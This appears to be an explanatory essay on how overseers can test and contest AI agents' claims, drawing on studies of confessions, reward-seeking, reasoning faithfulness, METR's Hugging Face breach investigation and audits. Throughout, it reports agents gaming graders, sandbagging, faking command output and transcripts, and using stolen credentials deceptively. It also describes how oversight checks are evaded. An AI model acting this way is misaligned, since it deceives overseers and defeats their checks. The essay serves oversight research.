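*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model should get more reward for confessing honestly. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the grader's tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the model gets more reward on average by cheating. When it then has to confess, a denial might also fool the grader half the time. But a model that cheated can point to evidence that the grader can easily check. If the grader accepts such an admission more than half the time,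 admitting the trick brings more reward on average than denying it.

In an experiment that supports this argument, OpenAI deliberately used the same weak grader to score a model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess in 22 percent of the cases where it misbehaved.

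Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it means that confessions help least with false statements the system doesn't know are false, which are the claims an overseer is most likely to encounter. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer the report's questions honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

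Questioning may also fail to reveal a model's motive. In one test, models had a reason to do badly on purpose because their developer would not release a model that scored above 50 percent. Some models admitted giving wrong answers but did not say they had done so to stay below the limit. An overseer could use such an admission to correct the answers but would not learn that the model was willing to underperform deliberately.

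### Siding with the grader

Training can also teach a model to give whatever answer its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training.

They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the program grading its work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a situation in which they could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. These are the shares that broke it:

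| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The leaders' preference was always the opposite of the grader's, so the later version followed the grader far more closely. An overseer who tested it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would take its 9 percent as a sign of good character. These versions of o3 were not products that people used, and the result comes from one kind of task. But in a set of other programming tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on.

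Every kind of questioning is complicated by the fact that a question can suggest which answer the overseer expects. "Are you sure about that?" suggests no, while a request to confirm a result suggests yes. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. A test of loyalty to users would have counted this as a pass.

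The honesty of a confession also depends on the grader. A model trained to win its grader's approval has good reason to confess honestly when the grader can check the evidence, but otherwise it might learn to write confessions that merely sound candid. OpenAI's results do not show this happening, but the word-count experiment involved failures that a grader could easily verify once the model pointed them out.

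### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer who can read it has something close to a witness's private notes, which can be very revealing. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

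The written reasoning can also expose ordinary mistakes. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then wrote a different final answer. A reader could catch this without knowing the answer in advance.

But a model can act for reasons it never writes down. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the two main versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30 to 32 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the model acted on the grader's supposed wishes without saying so. Even when the reasoning discussed the grader, it often did not lead clearly to the action.

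Anthropic found something similar by examining its models' internal activity. In about 5 percent of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned grading. When researchers weakened the internal pattern that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the unstated consideration affected what the model did.

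In Cooney and colleagues' study, another model that read the written reasoning was the best lie detector, scoring 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which gave this method an advantage. A model that had learned to lie in some other way might show no sign of it in its reasoning.

Confessions do not fill this gap. Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell when something such as a hint had influenced a model's answer. The monitor often did worse when given the model's confession than when given its written reasoning. They note that the confessions were meant to report wrongdoing, and following a hint isn't necessarily wrong.

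Højmark and colleagues conclude that the important question is whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else. They answered it by retraining copies of the model, which most overseers cannot do. But an overseer who suspects that a hint in the question produced an answer can ask again in a new conversation with the hint removed or reversed, which would have helped with ChatGPT in the 3M case. If the answer stays the same, the hint probably was not the cause, though the answer could still be wrong for another reason.

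## How could an overseer challenge one AI claim, step by step?

Suppose a phone company's billing program has a fault. A customer who moves from a $60 plan to a $30 plan halfway through the month should pay $45, but the program charges a test account the old price for the whole month. The company asks an AI agent to fix this. The next morning, the agent reports that it has repaired the program, that all tests pass and that no customer was overcharged.

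A manager has to decide whether to accept this. Asking the agent if it is sure would achieve little, since even a contradictory answer would justify only a closer look, not a rejection. The manager can instead follow steps based on the five conditions for a contestable claim. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps draw on what courts, investigators and legislators have done or proposed.

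### Make the claim definite

"No customer was overcharged" could mean that the repaired program charges everyone correctly, or that the faulty version never cost a real customer money. If the second statement is false, the company owes refunds. The manager should get the agent to commit to statements that a single fact could refute:

| What the agent reported | A definite version |
|---|---|
| It repaired the program | The program charges each plan's price only for the days the customer was on that plan |
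| All tests pass | The 412 tests that existed before the repair all pass, and the agent has not changed them |
| No customer was overcharged | None of the 200,000 invoices sent in October exceeds what the customer's contract allows |

The second row matters because an agent can make every test pass by deleting the ones that fail. The manager should keep copies of the original tests and both versions of the program so that the claim doesn't change during the review.

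The agent also needs a way to report that it could not finish. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the required method. An agent that can answer "I could not find the contracts for some customers" has less reason to invent a clean result.

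### Get records the agent did not write

Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* proposes four principles for criminal trials: safeguards before anyone uses a system as evidence, access to the system and its data, a right to contest the results, and a competent fact-finding process that keeps a human involved. Access includes the output of earlier runs. If the agent ran the tests twelve times and they passed only on the last run, the manager should see all twelve results, because the repair may have taken several attempts or the tests may pass only some of the time.

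The manager also needs the code changes, the October invoices, the customers' contracts and the payment processor's record of what people paid. Most of these belong to the company, so the manager can get evidence more easily than most criminal defendants can.

METR relied mainly on records. It spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted gaps, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorized message board. METR also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

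METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The manager could similarly pick payments at random from the processor's records and check whether each has a matching invoice in the files the agent supplied.

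In about 7 percent of METR's transcripts, agents had faked the result of at least one command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" apparently printed "SPOOFTEST". The fakes METR found were all small experiments, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. METR could still establish from the records that about 1,200 agents had used the board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. As a precaution against such fakes, the manager should get the payment records from the processor, not from the agent's log.

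### Rerun the work and check a sample

The manager should have someone rerun the original tests on a computer the agent cannot reach, and then try new cases, as Roth would let defendants do with forensic software. The new cases could include a customer who changes plans twice in a month, or on the last day of February. A fix that works only for a change in the middle of the month would fail these tests.

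Next, the company can run the repaired program on October's data and compare the results with the invoices it sent. This covers all 200,000 customers and should reveal anyone who paid too much because of the original fault. But if some contracts include a discount that both versions of the program leave out, they will produce the same wrong amount. To find such errors, someone has to work out bills from the contracts by hand, which is practical only for a sample.

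If a proportion *p* of a very large set of invoices is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* invoices contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of invoices that are wrong | Customers affected | Chance of finding an error in 40 | In 300 | In 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 33% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 4% | 26% | 95% |

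If 1 percent of the invoices are wrong, checking 40 finds an error about a third of the time, and checking 300 finds one about 95 percent of the time. So 300 correct invoices are good evidence that fewer than 1 percent are wrong, but they don't show that no customer was overcharged. If 200 customers had paid too much, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about three times out of four.

These figures assume that every invoice is equally likely to be in the sample. If the agent chooses the sample, it can leave out every invoice it knows to be wrong, and checking more invoices won't help. Even an honest agent might offer the invoices it worked on during the repair, which are the ones most likely to be right. So the manager should be the one to choose the sample, and only after the agent has handed in its work, so that the agent can't take extra care with those invoices.

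The manager can also look where errors are likely. Suppose the ignored discount affects half of the 4,000 customers on a discontinued plan. Those 2,000 people are 1 percent of all customers, and a random sample of 300 would include only about six people on the plan. Checking just ten invoices from the plan would find at least one error 99.9 percent of the time. But this works only if the manager guesses correctly where to look, so it should be done in addition to the random sample.

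### Have a second system argue against the claim

A second AI system can search far more invoices and code than the manager can. It should find a particular customer who paid too much and show the calculation. It might report that a customer's contract promises a $5 discount and that the October invoice left it out. The manager can confirm this by reading two documents, and the first agent can reply, perhaps by showing that the discount expired in September. In the debate experiments, weak judges benefited when they could check the critic's objections this way. A vaguer objection, such as that the program handles dates carelessly, should lead to another test but not refute the claim by itself.

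Roth calls this kind of help "delegated contestation", meaning a right to have another machine examine results that people may never fully understand. She also suggests involving defense representatives when developers design and test forensic software. At the phone company, the staff who handle complaints could help write the tests before the agent starts work, because they know which bills customers dispute.

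### Decide who bears the burden

Suppose the sample and the second system show no overcharge, but nobody can find the contracts of 60 customers on the discontinued plan. Those customers may have been entitled to the $5 discount.

Courts have sometimes required the challenger to resolve this kind of doubt. Roth describes a software expert who reported 19,500 errors in the code of the Alcotest breath tester, nine of which he believed could affect a reading. The court still admitted the results, partly because he couldn't say with reasonable certainty that an error had affected the case. As in the Post Office prosecutions, the people affected could not easily find the proof they needed.

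The phone company should bear the burden of proof, because it chose the agent, lost the contracts and would benefit from the claim. Giving all 60 customers the discount would cost $300, probably less than investigating further. The decision to use the repaired program is separate and needs less proof. The manager only has to be fairly confident that it is better than the old version, which will keep overcharging people until it is replaced.

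Roth suggests that a human expert who could be liable for an injustice should have to vouch for a machine's results. The company could likewise require a named employee to sign the statement that nobody overpaid. But Roth warns that a human who defers blindly to the machine adds nothing, so the employee needs enough time to check the work and the authority to refuse to sign.

### Claims that carry their own check

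On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared it correct the next day, before anyone could have read it all. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

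The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for confidence:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Computers did most of the work for the last three, but the first needed people who understood both Lean and number theory. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The phone company can get similar protection by writing its tests before the agent begins.

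Checking the statement matters because the code may prove something other than the claim. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before relying on such AI-generated code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture. Someone who heard only that the paper came with Lean code might still have assumed that a computer had checked the main result, just as the manager might assume that the tests cover every kind of bill.

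A correct proof can also be very hard to understand. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate computer checks and found no errors. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with help from AI systems. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Mathematicians could be sure the proof was right before they could explain why it worked.

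A programmer could use the same approach to prove that the billing program follows a formal version of the contract rules for every possible bill. That would be stronger evidence than any number of tests. People would still have to check that the formal rules match the contracts and that employees entered the right details for each customer, because a mistake in either could have made someone pay too much in October.

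### Is the challenge worth the cost?

METR's investigation took three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices. It also ran up about $400,000 in AI model fees, which OpenAI waived, or about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The phone company's review would cost much less, but checking 300 invoices by hand would still take 25 hours if each took five minutes. The company couldn't do this for every report from an agent that finishes several jobs a day.

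The best reply is to start with checks that take little human time, such as rerunning the tests and comparing the two versions' invoices, and to base any further checking on how much harm an error would do. The company can also reduce the delay by using the repaired program for a few thousand customers first. This reply is weaker for errors that are rare but very harmful. The company would need to check about 30,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error that affects one in 10,000, and a gradual release doesn't help if the first failure is a disaster.

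### What if the challenger makes the same mistakes?

The second system may misread the contracts in the same way as the first. Suppose 10 percent of the agent's reports are wrong. If the second system catches 80 percent of the wrong reports, the company still accepts wrong reports in 2 percent of all cases. If the two systems share most of their misunderstandings and the second catches only 20 percent, that rises to 8 percent.

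METR faced this problem because its transcripts were too long to read. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis by the same model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but was not confident it would have noticed.

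It helps to use checks that are likely to fail in different ways. In 2026, AI agents turned out to be very good at finding bugs in the program that checks Lean proofs. Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a bug in one checker will hopefully not be in another. Claude wrote one of the new checkers under Breitner's supervision and also helped find the Riemann proof. This might look like a conflict of interest, but that checker has its own formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, and other checkers also accepted Alpöge's work.

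To check the billing claim, the manager could use a model from another developer along with a spreadsheet and the payment records. The manager could also put 20 known errors into a copy of the invoices and count how many the second model finds. If it finds no errors in the real invoices, that is reassuring if it caught 18 of the planted ones but means little if it caught five. This test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. There is no complete reply for an investigation like METR's, which depended on interpreting more text than people could read.

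### When the code is confidential

The phone company owns its billing program but not the AI agent, and the agent's developer may refuse to reveal the agent's training data or full written reasoning. The manager can still use the company's own records to check whether customers paid too much, without knowing how the agent works. But confidentiality is a serious obstacle when the claim is about the agent itself, such as a developer's assurance that its agents do not falsify logs.

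One solution is to let a trusted outsider examine the system on everyone's behalf. Roth argues that trade secrets should not keep important code from a criminal defendant, but she also suggests that experts could test software confidentially, much as American regulators test drugs. Illinois will require something like this from January 1, 2028. Under a law signed in July 2026, companies with advanced models and more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay for an independent audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs.

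These audits will test whether developers follow the law's requirements, including their own published plans for preventing catastrophes, not whether individual claims about invoices are true. Developers can restrict copying and note-taking, as the maker of TrueAllele tried to do with defense experts. They need to publish only a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer also chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

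METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI had given it access voluntarily, which created a related problem. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting the report, it considered that companies might stop inviting investigators after serious incidents. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators get. That access would help make investigators independent, but people outside the investigation would still have to trust conclusions they could not check.

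### Systems trained until they pass

A developer might also train an agent to pass the same checks that an overseer uses. The agent could then get better at billing, or it could get better at satisfying managers instead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found examples of the second outcome in its own training. One agent was supposed to recreate a program. It exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task.

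Agents can also prepare for a check that they have only read about. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked out how to produce the secret codes that were supposed to prove success. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that a grader would also read their transcripts to see whether they had used the permitted method. So they developed ways to fake parts of the transcripts, although OpenAI was not running that check.

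Training against a check does little harm if the only way to pass is to be right. A system trained to satisfy Lean's checkers has to produce valid proofs, provided that people have specified the correct statement to prove and the checkers have no bugs. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit such bugs instead of writing a proof without being asked to, though some people worried that agents would. For the billing claim, recalculating invoices from contracts and payments comes fairly close to a check that only a correct claim can pass, while a manager's impression of a well-written report does not.

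The overseer can also keep some checks secret, change them often and never use the results for training. This helps for a while. But if a developer discards each version of an agent that fails a secret check and releases the first that passes, the check has influenced which version people use, even though nobody trained on it. The released agent may be more reliable, or it may have a fault that the check misses. New checks can reduce this risk, but nobody has found a way to eliminate it for claims that people have to judge from incomplete evidence.
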